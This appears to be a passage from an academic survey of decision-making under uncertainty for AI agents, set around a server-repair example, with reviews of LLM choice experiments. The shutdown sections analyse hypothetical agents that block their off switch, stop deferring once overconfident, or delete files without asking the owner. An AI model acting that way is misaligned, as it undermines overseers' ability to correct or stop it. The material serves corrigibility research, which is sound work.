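A designer can test an analysis on past faults, but an agent also needs a way to assign credences to claims it hasn't had time to check. Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction to do this. It replaces the requirement that nobody can ever exploit the agent's credences with one that a real program can meet.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every logical sentence φ. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements as the days pass.

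A trader is a program that sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It can think for longer each day, but only for a time that is polynomial in n. If Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares it buys on day i, with sales counted as negative, then its net worth on day n is

Σᵢ Σ_φ Tᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

where i runs from 1 to n, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Many truth values remain unsettled, so the trader's net worth is calculated for every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these figures never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

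For example, suppose the theorem prover has proved "φ or ψ", but neither sentence can be proved separately. The reasoner prices φ at 0.2 and ψ at 0.3. A trader who buys ten shares in each pays 5 and holds shares worth at least 10, without knowing which sentence is true. A reasoner that kept these prices would lose money forever, so a logical inductor eventually has to change them.

This criterion has many consequences. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer to run on larger inputs. A logical inductor learns to be confident by day n that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take centuries. If digits of π are too hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit is 7. It could also learn from thousands of repair jobs that the quick analysis agrees with the complete trace 80 per cent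 of the time.

The prices also converge, and in the limit they satisfy the laws of probability, though they may violate them before then. The criterion permits any finite loss, so a trader may make a large profit before the prices improve, and the reasoner may be badly wrong on any particular day.

A reasoner that sets prices can also face sentences about those prices, such as "the price of this sentence is below 0.5". Traders want to buy if the price is below 0.5, because the sentence is then true, and want to sell otherwise, because it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring a trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader then can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, and there is always a price at which the orders balance.

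Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but describe it as impractical. It runs extremely slowly, and no one can calculate in general how long it will take to become accurate. *ARCHES* adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

### From credences to acts

Logical induction has no way to direct its computation to the questions an agent needs answered, such as which model the server agent's own logs support. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate decision-maker could consult a partly trained logical inductor to find out which facts are relevant, but they leave this as speculation.

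The agent also needs a way to evaluate acts it won't take. Suppose a deterministic agent proves that it will apply fix 1. "The agent applies fix 2" is then provably false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. But to compare the fixes, the agent needs to judge sensibly what would happen if it applied fix 2. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about this before the proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that it will.

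Oesterheld and colleagues deal with choice directly. At each step, their agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps trying that hypothesis's recommendations. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these trials falls further and further below the total promised.

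Suppose one hypothesis recommends the quick analysis on every job and promises a reward of 71 (before rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1), while the agent expects only 50 from its current method. The agent has to keep trying the analysis, which earns 72 on average, so the hypothesis beats its promise by an average of 1 per trial. The agent can't reject the hypothesis forever and eventually has to raise its estimate to at least 71. Because its estimates can't be too high in the long run, it also has to earn that much. The agent can do all this without a credence in model 1.

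The theory also covers a case where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. One option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows all the logical facts and chooses deterministically would know its choice in advance, which would make the other option look better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids this contradiction because it learns from experience that the second option gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

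These guarantees apply only in the long run, and the agent considers only the immediate reward from each choice. The second condition is also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for wiping the customer's disk, the agent has to try wiping it. Oesterheld and colleagues don't offer advice on single decisions, and argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, for instance, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Bounded optimality defines the best program for a particular machine and set of environments, but it doesn't give a general way to find that program.

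### When the designer's prior is imprecise

Bounded optimality keeps expected utility but has the designer, rather than the agent, maximise it. In Russell and Subramanian's version, the utility function is the designer's, and the agent's program need not represent it. The best program might be a fixed list of instructions that contains no probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues depart further from subjective expected utility, since their standard doesn't require anyone to have a prior over environments.

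A designer who uses expected utility to choose a program still needs p(E), and may have no better grounds for exact numbers than the agent did. Sometimes the designer can choose without exact numbers. For example, a program that runs the quick analysis and follows it has an expected utility of 72 at every credence in model 1, so the designer should prefer it to any immediate repair if that credence is between 0.28 and 0.72.

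If the range is 0.3 to 0.9 instead, the designer choosing a program faces the same problem the agent originally faced. Applying fix 1 immediately is worth 90 at the top of the range and 30 at the bottom. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both programs. Maxmin selects the analysis, and so does minimax regret, because the analysis has a worst-case regret of 18, compared with 42 for fix 1. Choosing a whole program in advance at least prevents the reversals that can occur when a maxmin agent updates its beliefs and chooses again at each step.

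The analysis's success rate may also be uncertain. If it was right on 40 of 50 past faults, a likelihood cut-off of a tenth leaves success rates from about 0.66 to 0.90, which makes the program worth between 58 and 82. The program still beats the rollback, but it no longer clearly beats a fix that might be worth 70. The designer can narrow this range by testing the analysis on more faults, which is often easier than justifying a credence about the next fault.

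More testing won't help if the past faults differ from the ones the agent will meet. When the power supply is failing, the analysis still selects one of its two models, the matching fix does nothing, and the program is worth −8. If the rollback is still worth 45 in that case, and power failures account for more than about a third of the jobs, the designer should skip the analysis and have the agent roll back every time.

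## Deciding whose caution an agent should act on

If an agent that repairs servers applies the wrong fix, the server's owner suffers the outage and the agent loses nothing. Rational owners can also want different repairs. When the credence in model 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, a hospital might want the rollback, which is worth 45 under either model, while a games company might prefer to risk a fix. The agent's attitude to uncertainty is therefore a design choice, and someone has to decide whose attitude it should have.

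### Users, developers and regulators

An AI agent may stand in for the individual user, or for people who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the choice between them the moral proxy problem. Most designers skip this question by making the agent risk-neutral, so that it maximises the expected value of the goal they gave it. Thoma tests risk neutrality with a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, and has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people at the second, where it otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral agent picks the second, and would still pick it if the chance were 34 per cent. Many people would choose to save the one person, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

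*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two kinds of product. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant should, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude set by its developer. The choice between them depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's pension and wins. If caution is only a way of getting money, the client has lost nothing. If the client minds the gamble itself, the adviser has done something the client didn't want, and an agent in the adviser's place should have copied the client's caution.

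If agents copied their users' attitudes to risk, most would be cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues report experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse and 13 to 29 per cent were risk neutral. But acting on a user's caution about one outcome can make an agent reckless about another. If a passenger hates being late, for example, a self-driving car might calculate that driving 30 mph over the speed limit is the most reliable way to arrive on time.

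An agent can adopt a user's caution without adopting the user's beliefs. The smooth ambiguity rule suits this because the user can supply the curve that expresses caution and the agent can supply the weights on the distributions in the credal set.

Developers have reason to limit what users can choose, because a company that sells a reckless agent may share the blame for what the agent does. A Canadian tribunal has already held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot wrongly promised. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees of developer control, from copying the user's attitude to risk completely to fixing one attitude for everybody. In between, a developer might copy users within limits, let them adjust a default, or offer a menu. They model the menu on a broker's table of three investment portfolios. Over 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a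 year with a worst loss of 14 per cent, and the aggressive one 10 per cent a year with a worst loss of 44.4 per cent. A buyer of repair agents could choose from a similar table of outages and lost data.

Society could also set the rule, through regulation or shared moral standards. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, a carpool driver needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because they repaired them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. An owner who would have wanted fix 1 could fairly complain about an agent that always rolls back. The objection is persuasive when the gains and losses are of similar size and the owner can recover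 from either. It is weak when the loss is a hospital's patient records.

### A thousand copies

Thoma thinks risk neutrality is much more attractive from the designer's point of view. Suppose the rescue centre's software will face the same choice 100 times, with independent results. Always taking the sure option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. In another of Thoma's cases, a car can avoid a small chance of killing two people by accepting a chance three times as large of killing one. Many drivers might accept that trade once, but over 100,000 repetitions it raises expected deaths from 200 to 300. An agent that respects each user's caution can therefore produce an overall result that hardly anyone would choose.

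This argument depends on independence, which Thoma states as an assumption, and on the probabilities being right. Suppose the true chance of saving the three people is 30 per cent, but every copy of the software uses 50 per cent. Over 100 choices, always gambling then saves 90 people on average and has about a 78 per cent chance of saving fewer than the sure option would, and that chance approaches certainty as the number of choices grows.

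Suppose 1,000 copies of the server agent each apply fix 1, with a 50% chance that model 1 is right. The faults may be unrelated, or they may all come from one bad update, in which case if model 1 is wrong for one copy, it is wrong for all.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility per server | close to 50 | 100 or 0 |
| Expected average | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the average | 1.6 | 50 |
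| Chance that fewer than 400 servers recover | under one in a billion | one half |

If ρ is the correlation between any two repairs and n is the number of copies, the standard deviation of the average is

50 · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 1.6 to about 16, and adding more copies barely lowers it.

A neutral maximiser that adds up utility over the copies is indifferent between the two columns, since both are worth 50,000 in total. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the parts are independent. A customer with one server may also be indifferent, since their chance of a working server is one half in both cases. But a hospital network that needs 400 working servers has a reason to care which column applies, as do an insurer that can pay for 600 failures but not 1,000 and a regulator responsible for everyone who depends on those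 servers.

They can all keep SEU by assigning utilities to what happens to the whole fleet instead of adding up a separate utility for each server. An expected utility maximiser whose utility function treats fewer than 400 working servers as a catastrophe will avoid the shared gamble.

The fleet can also hedge, which a single server can't. If half the copies apply fix 1 and half apply fix 2, then 500 servers recover from a shared fault whichever model is right. The average utility is 50 at every credence, which beats the rollback's 45. But when the evidence favours one model, hedging leaves some owners worse off. At a credence of 0.6, the owners whose servers get fix 2 have an expected utility of 40 instead of 60, so an agent acting strictly for its own user wouldn't take part.

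If the copies can act in turn, even the neutral maximiser should care whether the fault is shared. If it is, the maximiser can try fix 1 on one server, see whether it works, and apply the right fix to the other 999. This raises the expected total from 50,000 to at least 99,950.

Repeating a decision across many copies of an agent doesn't average out ambiguity when every copy faces the same unknown. Suppose all 1,000 servers came from one supplier, but nobody knows which. Fix 1 will average either about 30 or about 70, depending on the supplier, and the designer has no better grounds for weighting those two results than an agent repairing a single server had. The designer therefore can't use the long-run average to justify neutrality toward ambiguity in this case.

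### The off-switch game

The agent could also leave the decision to the person it works for. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose to do this. The agent tries to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, propose the act and let the person decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

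Suppose the server agent wants to delete some old files to free up space. It has credence 0.7 that the owner doesn't need them.

| Agent's choice | Owner doesn't need the files | Owner needs the files | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them now | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Propose it and wait | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the owner will stop the deletion exactly when it would do harm. If U is the act's utility to the owner, the advantage of waiting is

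E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is 18 here and can't be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the theorem about free information again, with the owner's decision as the information. An agent that treated the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, would have no such reason to leave it working.

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 28 − 46e, so the agent should delete the files without asking when e is above about 0.39. An agent that is certain the owner doesn't need the files expects 40 from deleting them and 40(1 − e) from waiting, so it goes ahead if there is any chance of a mistake. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

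Making the agent as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because it then can't tell which acts are worth proposing. In simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more acts to choose from. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer, and simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire when each has only part of the information.

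Model uncertainty creates a worse problem because the agent's incentive to wait comes from its doubt, and a Bayesian agent can lose that doubt even when all its models are wrong. If the possibilities it considers don't include what its owner actually wants, years of data may make it certain of a wrong answer. It will then stop asking just when the owner most needs to correct it.

### People who err or can't compare

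Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuilt the game around an agent that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. They assume that the agent aims only to maximise the person's utility, maximises expected utility, and learns by Bayes' rule with exact probabilities. The agent also knows how often the person errs. Errors are most likely when two options are almost equally good.

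| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is certain what the person wants | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Agent is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on the amount of error and uncertainty |

If asking has any cost, an agent that is certain of a person's utility function never defers, even to a person who never errs. An uncertain agent defers only if the benefit of asking exceeds the cost, so in the deletion example it would ask if asking cost less than 18. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which the agent learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. Agents that kept only their single best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred, while agents that kept an approximate range of possible functions sometimes deferred.

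One argument for incomplete preferences starts with how developers train language models, which usually involves showing people two answers and requiring them to pick one. Suppose an owner cares about both uptime and privacy and can't compare two repairs that trade one against the other. If forced to choose, the owner may favour uptime on Monday and privacy on Tuesday. These choices look like mistakes to the agent, and if it is certain about the owner's utilities, it will never defer. Letting the owner answer "I can't compare these" removes the problem. If the owner makes no other errors, no alternative is then clearly better than deferring. This doesn't prove that deferring is best, because the agent may also be unable to compare its own options.

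Here the person's preferences are incomplete, but the agent still has exact credences. Benavoli and colleagues reply to critics who want sets of probabilities that exact Bayesian learning can represent a person's imprecise preferences. They are right, but this doesn't give an agent grounds for an exact credence about which supplier made a server. They also accept Garber and colleagues' point that the guarantees can fail if the person and the agent have different beliefs about the world. An owner may refuse fix 1 because they believe model 2, even if they want the server working as much as the agent does.

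### Putting shutdown first

Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another. Benavoli and colleagues need them for an agent that should obey a shutdown command, never trigger one itself, and otherwise do its job. They first try adding a bonus for obeying. Suppose obeying is worth 1,000 and each repair the agent could make by staying on is worth 100. The agent obeys if it could make nine repairs, but ignores the command if it could make eleven, which are worth 1,100. No finite bonus works for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes every repair equally good, because infinity plus 45 is the same as infinity plus 100.

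Their solution is a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the value of the repairs only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, as did the server agent that would accept no risk of losing data in exchange for more uptime.

The same difficulty arises when obedience is uncertain. Suppose a repair has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the connection that carries shutdown commands. An agent that gives obedience absolute priority would refuse the repair, and might spend all day testing the connection. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which could stop an agent from ever driving a car. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and engineers can build systems that fail safely. This is reasonable when the command has already arrived,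 but less so when an agent is planning around commands that might not reach it.

The three requirements in Benavoli and colleagues' title are also less general than they sound. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Nayebi's lexicographic design provably meets criteria for accepting correction without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want. An agent needs that uncertainty if its only reason to defer is that the person may know better, but an agent built to obey does not. The obedient agent would stop for the toddler, and so would Benavoli and colleagues' agent, because they assume that people make no mistakes about shutdown.

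### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley, who argued that money pumps don't establish completeness, has a different use for incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his earlier result about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. If their preferences are transitive and meet several other conditions, and they plan by reasoning backwards, they will try to prevent the switch from being pressed when they expect to achieve more by staying on, and try to get it pressed when they expect to do better switched off.

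Thornley's proposal is to remove the preference. The agent can prefer one history to another if both last equally long, but has no preference between histories of different lengths. With some further conditions, it then compares plans separately for each possible stopping time and ignores how a plan changes the chances of those times. For example, suppose blocking the off switch takes effort worth 2:

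| Plan | Chance of stopping early | Utility if stopped early | Utility if it runs on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 30 | 100 | 65 |
| Block the switch | 0.1 | 28 | 98 | 91 |

An agent that maximizes subjective expected utility (SEU) blocks the shutdown switch. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because doing so yields 30 rather than 28 in one case and 100 rather than 98 in the other. Gaps in preferences like those of Thornley's agent needn't let a trader force losses on the agent.

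The main objection is that owners care how long an agent runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the usefulness in question is only relative to the length of the history. The numbers in the table can stay the same if "block the switch" is replaced with "move to another machine before this one overheats". Here the owner wants the agent to move, but the agent won't give up 2 to do so. A designer could count only a press of the switch as ending a history, so that a crash makes a history worse without making it shorter. The agent would then protect itself from overheating, provided it could tell a crash from a shutdown in situations its training didn't cover.

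### When caution makes an agent less safe

These departures from SEU have different justifications. The case for a credal set is about rationality, because the evidence doesn't support an exact number. That would be true even if the agent shared its owner's goals exactly and never needed correction. Giving shutdown priority, or having no preference about when to stop, is justified by safety. This justification applies even to an agent with perfectly good credences, because its goals may be wrong. Thornley's agent could easily compare a long history with a short one, but its designer deliberately leaves it without a preference between them. A proof that rational agents have complete preferences would not by itself be a reason to add one.

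A rule that makes an agent cautious about its owner's judgment can lead it to bypass the owner. Suppose an agent can either delete the old files now or ask the owner first, and its credence that the owner doesn't need them is 0.9. Deleting them now is worth 30, and asking is worth 36 − 42e, where e is the chance that the owner gives the wrong answer. An SEU agent that puts e at 0.1 values asking at 31.8, so it asks. A maxmin agent that can say only that e is between 0 and 0.3 values asking at its worst case of 23.4, so it deletes the files without asking.

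A designer can prevent this by using the cautious rule only to choose among repairs and by requiring approval for any deletion, whatever the agent thinks of the owner's judgment. Someone then has to decide whose approval counts, and on a shared server those people may disagree about the files.

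## Measuring how existing AI agents choose under uncertainty

Once designers have picked a decision standard, they need to find out whether their agent follows it. The server agent's repair record isn't a good guide, because chance also affects whether a fix works. Experts could judge which repair was right in each case, but they are expensive and often disagree. Designers can also check whether the agent's choices are consistent with each other in the way the standard requires, which they can do without knowing the outcomes or the right answers.

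### A scale from random choice to strict maximisation

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, takes this approach and treats conformity to SEU as a matter of degree. In Helzner's model, the probability that an agent chooses act a is

P(a) = e^(α · EU(a)) / Σ_b e^(α · EU(b))

where the sum runs over the available acts b, and utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The number α is the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. At an α of 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows, it comes closer to always picking the act with the highest expected utility.

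Suppose the server agent has credence 0.6 in model 1 and must choose between fix 1 and the rollback. On the 0-to-1 scale, fix 1 has an expected utility of 0.6 and the rollback 0.45. The agent picks fix 1 half the time if α is 0, 82 per cent of the time if α is 10, and 99.8 per cent of the time if α is 40.

The odds of choosing one act over another depend on α times the gap between their expected utilities. If an observer knows the gaps, and they aren't all zero, the observer can infer α from the agent's choices. But the gaps depend on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which the observer usually doesn't know. For example, fix 1 beats the rollback by 0.15 both when the agent has credence 0.6 in model 1 and values the rollback at 0.45, and when those numbers are 0.5 and 0.35.

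A wider variety of choices can in principle separate beliefs from utilities. In Helzner's simulations, realistic amounts of data gave fairly good estimates of α but hardly separated beliefs from utilities. Increasing the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27 per cent. Replacing half of the 50 choices with lotteries that had stated probabilities narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 per cent, even though such lotteries should reveal utilities directly because the agent's own beliefs play no part.

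The estimate of α also depends on assumptions, because doubling every gap in expected utility and halving α would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. Helzner limits this problem by fixing the ends of the utility scale and putting priors on the beliefs and utilities, but values of α from differently designed tests still can't be compared.

### Two models and two tasks

Helzner tried the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024. In one task, the models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among gambles on urns, some of which had partly unknown contents. The gambles paid between $0 and $3. Helzner ran each task at five temperatures, with about 300 choices at each. Raising the temperature setting makes a language model's output more random, so one would expect α to fall.

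| Model | Task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | Urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's α on the urns fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. Claude's varied without a clear trend, but temperature may still have affected its choices. On the insurance task, the test could reliably detect only changes in α of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and even GPT-4o's change on that task was smaller.

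The results also don't show whether the extra randomness from a higher temperature affected the models' assessments or their choices. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, then chose based on those assessments.

### Why the measure can't detect ambiguity aversion

Helzner explains that the urn task can't test for ambiguity aversion, because the model estimates a separate set of payoff probabilities for each gamble. Nothing requires the probabilities for different bets on the same urn to be consistent with each other.

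A maxmin agent judges each bet on Ellsberg's urn by its lowest chance of winning, and no single probability function gives all four of those chances. But a model that treats the bets separately can use each of these chances as the agent's credence in winning that bet. The maxmin agent then looks like a perfect expected utility maximiser with pessimistic beliefs, and gets a high α.

If the estimated beliefs can't account for some of the agent's caution, the estimate of α falls instead, and the caution looks like random error. Telling these explanations apart would require a model with its own parameter for ambiguity, such as the weight that the Hurwicz rule puts on the worst case.

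### Small language models and unknown urns

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested for ambiguity aversion more directly. They offered language models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a prize, such as $30. They varied the prize and randomized the order of the options.

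The models were small open ones from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. Most chose the known urn nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed to have no preference, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

Risk aversion doesn't explain this for Qwen3-4B. When it chose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds, and could reason before answering, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum.

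However, choosing the known urn doesn't violate SEU in this test. An agent with credence 0.49 in red should choose the known urn every time, and an agent with credence 0.5 is indifferent, so it may do the same. To find a violation, the experimenters would need to add a second bet in which black wins, and make the prize for the unknown urn slightly larger, say $31 instead of $30. An SEU agent must give at least one of the colours a probability of at least one half, so if it prefers more money, it would choose the unknown urn when betting on that colour.

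The preference also changed with the model's simulated mood. Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it slightly more averse to the unknown urn, while adding a "sadness" vector to its internal activations made it less averse. When the experimenters told it to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble with known odds. A designer who measures an agent's caution under one system prompt can't assume it will be the same under another.

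Tak and colleagues also tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned first. They scored any answer that two options were incomparable as a failure of completeness, so an agent designed to have gaps in its preferences, like Thornley's, would fail that test. In the continuity and independence tests, they told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so passing shows that a model can follow that instruction and do the sums.

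Qwen3-4B's pricing of small goods is harder to defend as a policy. When the experimenters asked it to price items such as mugs and notebooks, it would pay up to $7.89 on average but sell for as little as $5.17. If it acted on those prices, a trader could sell it an item, buy the item back and keep $2.72.

### Replacing numbers with words

A disk failure is more likely to appear in a server log as "unlikely" than with a probability of 0.25. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such wording changes a model's choices. They asked each of seven models, including GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and three sizes of Qwen2.5, to choose one lottery from each of 35 pairs, 256 times per pair.

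They first fitted prospect theory to choices with numerical probabilities. The theory describes people as giving losses more weight than equal gains and misjudging probabilities in regular ways. It fitted two of the seven models poorly from the start. The fitted weight on losses ranged from 0.01 to 4 across the models, compared with 2.63 for people.

Then they estimated the probability each model assigned to each of 14 phrases, such as "highly likely" and "doubtful". For each phrase, they looked for the numerical chance of a prize at which the model was equally likely to choose the number or the phrase. Finally, they replaced the numbers in the lotteries with the closest matching phrases and fitted the theory again.

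For most models, the general attitude to risk changed little, but the weight on losses and the treatment of probabilities changed more. The estimates for Qwen2.5-32B also changed, but less than those for the smaller models. So swapping a phrase for a number, or the reverse, could change a model's choices even when the model had treated the two as equally good.

The matching is imperfect because a phrase is vaguer than a number. A model that tends to avoid vague odds might interpret "likely" as 80 per cent but choose as if it meant exactly 70 per cent. The matched number then combines the model's interpretation of the phrase with its caution. Wang and colleagues also turned off the open models' reasoning and told the other two models not to calculate expected values. An agent that does calculate them might be steadier, provided it converts each phrase to a number consistently.

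### Good decisions from bad forecasts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each language model nine programming tasks, one after another. For each task, the model stated its estimated chance of success and then accepted or declined. Success on an accepted task earned $1 and failure cost $1. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. They repeated this with 512 sequences of offers.

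The models mostly accepted an offer if their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. The threshold could depend on how much money the model had made so far. If p is the threshold at a profit of w, the model is indifferent there, so its utility function u satisfies

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Barkan and colleagues calculated a utility function for each model from the thresholds. These functions all increased with profit and showed risk aversion. The researchers concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances the models themselves had stated.

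This conclusion depends almost entirely on the thresholds. Rearranging the equation shows that the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. That ratio is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1, so the calculated utility always increases with profit. A threshold can also be easy to fit, since a model that accepted 95 per cent of offers would match a threshold of zero at least 95 per cent of the time. The prompt included instructions to maximise profit but also to decline any contract the models weren't confident about, so some of their risk aversion may come from following the second instruction.

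Most models' forecasts separated easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, but all the models overestimated how often they would succeed. Even after several failures, their average stated chance of success stayed above 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profits rose, mainly because it became more cautious about acting on its forecasts. It lowered them only a little but learned to accept only about half the offers.

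More information about a task didn't reliably help either. In another experiment, ten model configurations worked on 499 software problems and updated their forecasts after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. The server agent could therefore choose the repair it estimates to be best and still choose badly, because it overestimates how often its fixes work.

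### Diagnosis and deferral

Medical diagnosis adds the option of passing the decision to someone else. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on diagnostic cases in heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate prompt, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

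They used these answers to estimate the loss each model seemed to assign to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these losses are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The model should then rule the illness out when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between.

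The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the best choice under different sets of costs. The last column covers decisions made after the experimenters added the model's earlier probability estimate to the prompt.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
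| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The models were bad at describing their own priorities. Fitted costs have an advantage because the experimenters chose them to fit the decisions, but the gap is large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. High scores in the middle column can also be misleading. In some settings, some models deferred in almost every case, so a deferral cost near zero predicts nearly all their decisions.

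The last column is a problem for treating these models as SEU agents. Reminding an SEU agent of its own credence shouldn't change what it does, but when the prompt included the probability, the models deferred less and acted as if deferring had lower utility. Perhaps they hadn't worked out a probability before deciding whether to defer. If so, a designer could get more consistent decisions by making the agent write down a probability first.

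Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its fitted costs in the right direction, but moved them the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. Giving the models the correct probability of illness also changed the costs they seemed to be using. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model would gain if only its beliefs improved, but these predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). A designer who gives an agent better forecasts therefore needs to retest its decisions.

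### How people compare

People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states. The participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 was split between the remaining two.

To score each person, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they would have to shrink the person's budgets before the choices stopped contradicting a given theory. A score of 0.9 means inconsistent choices wasted up to 10 per cent of the budget. Nobody fitted subjective expected utility perfectly, and 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9. The scores for expected utility were very similar in another experiment, where participants knew that each of the three states had a probability of 1/3. Not knowing the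 odds therefore didn't make people less consistent with expected utility.

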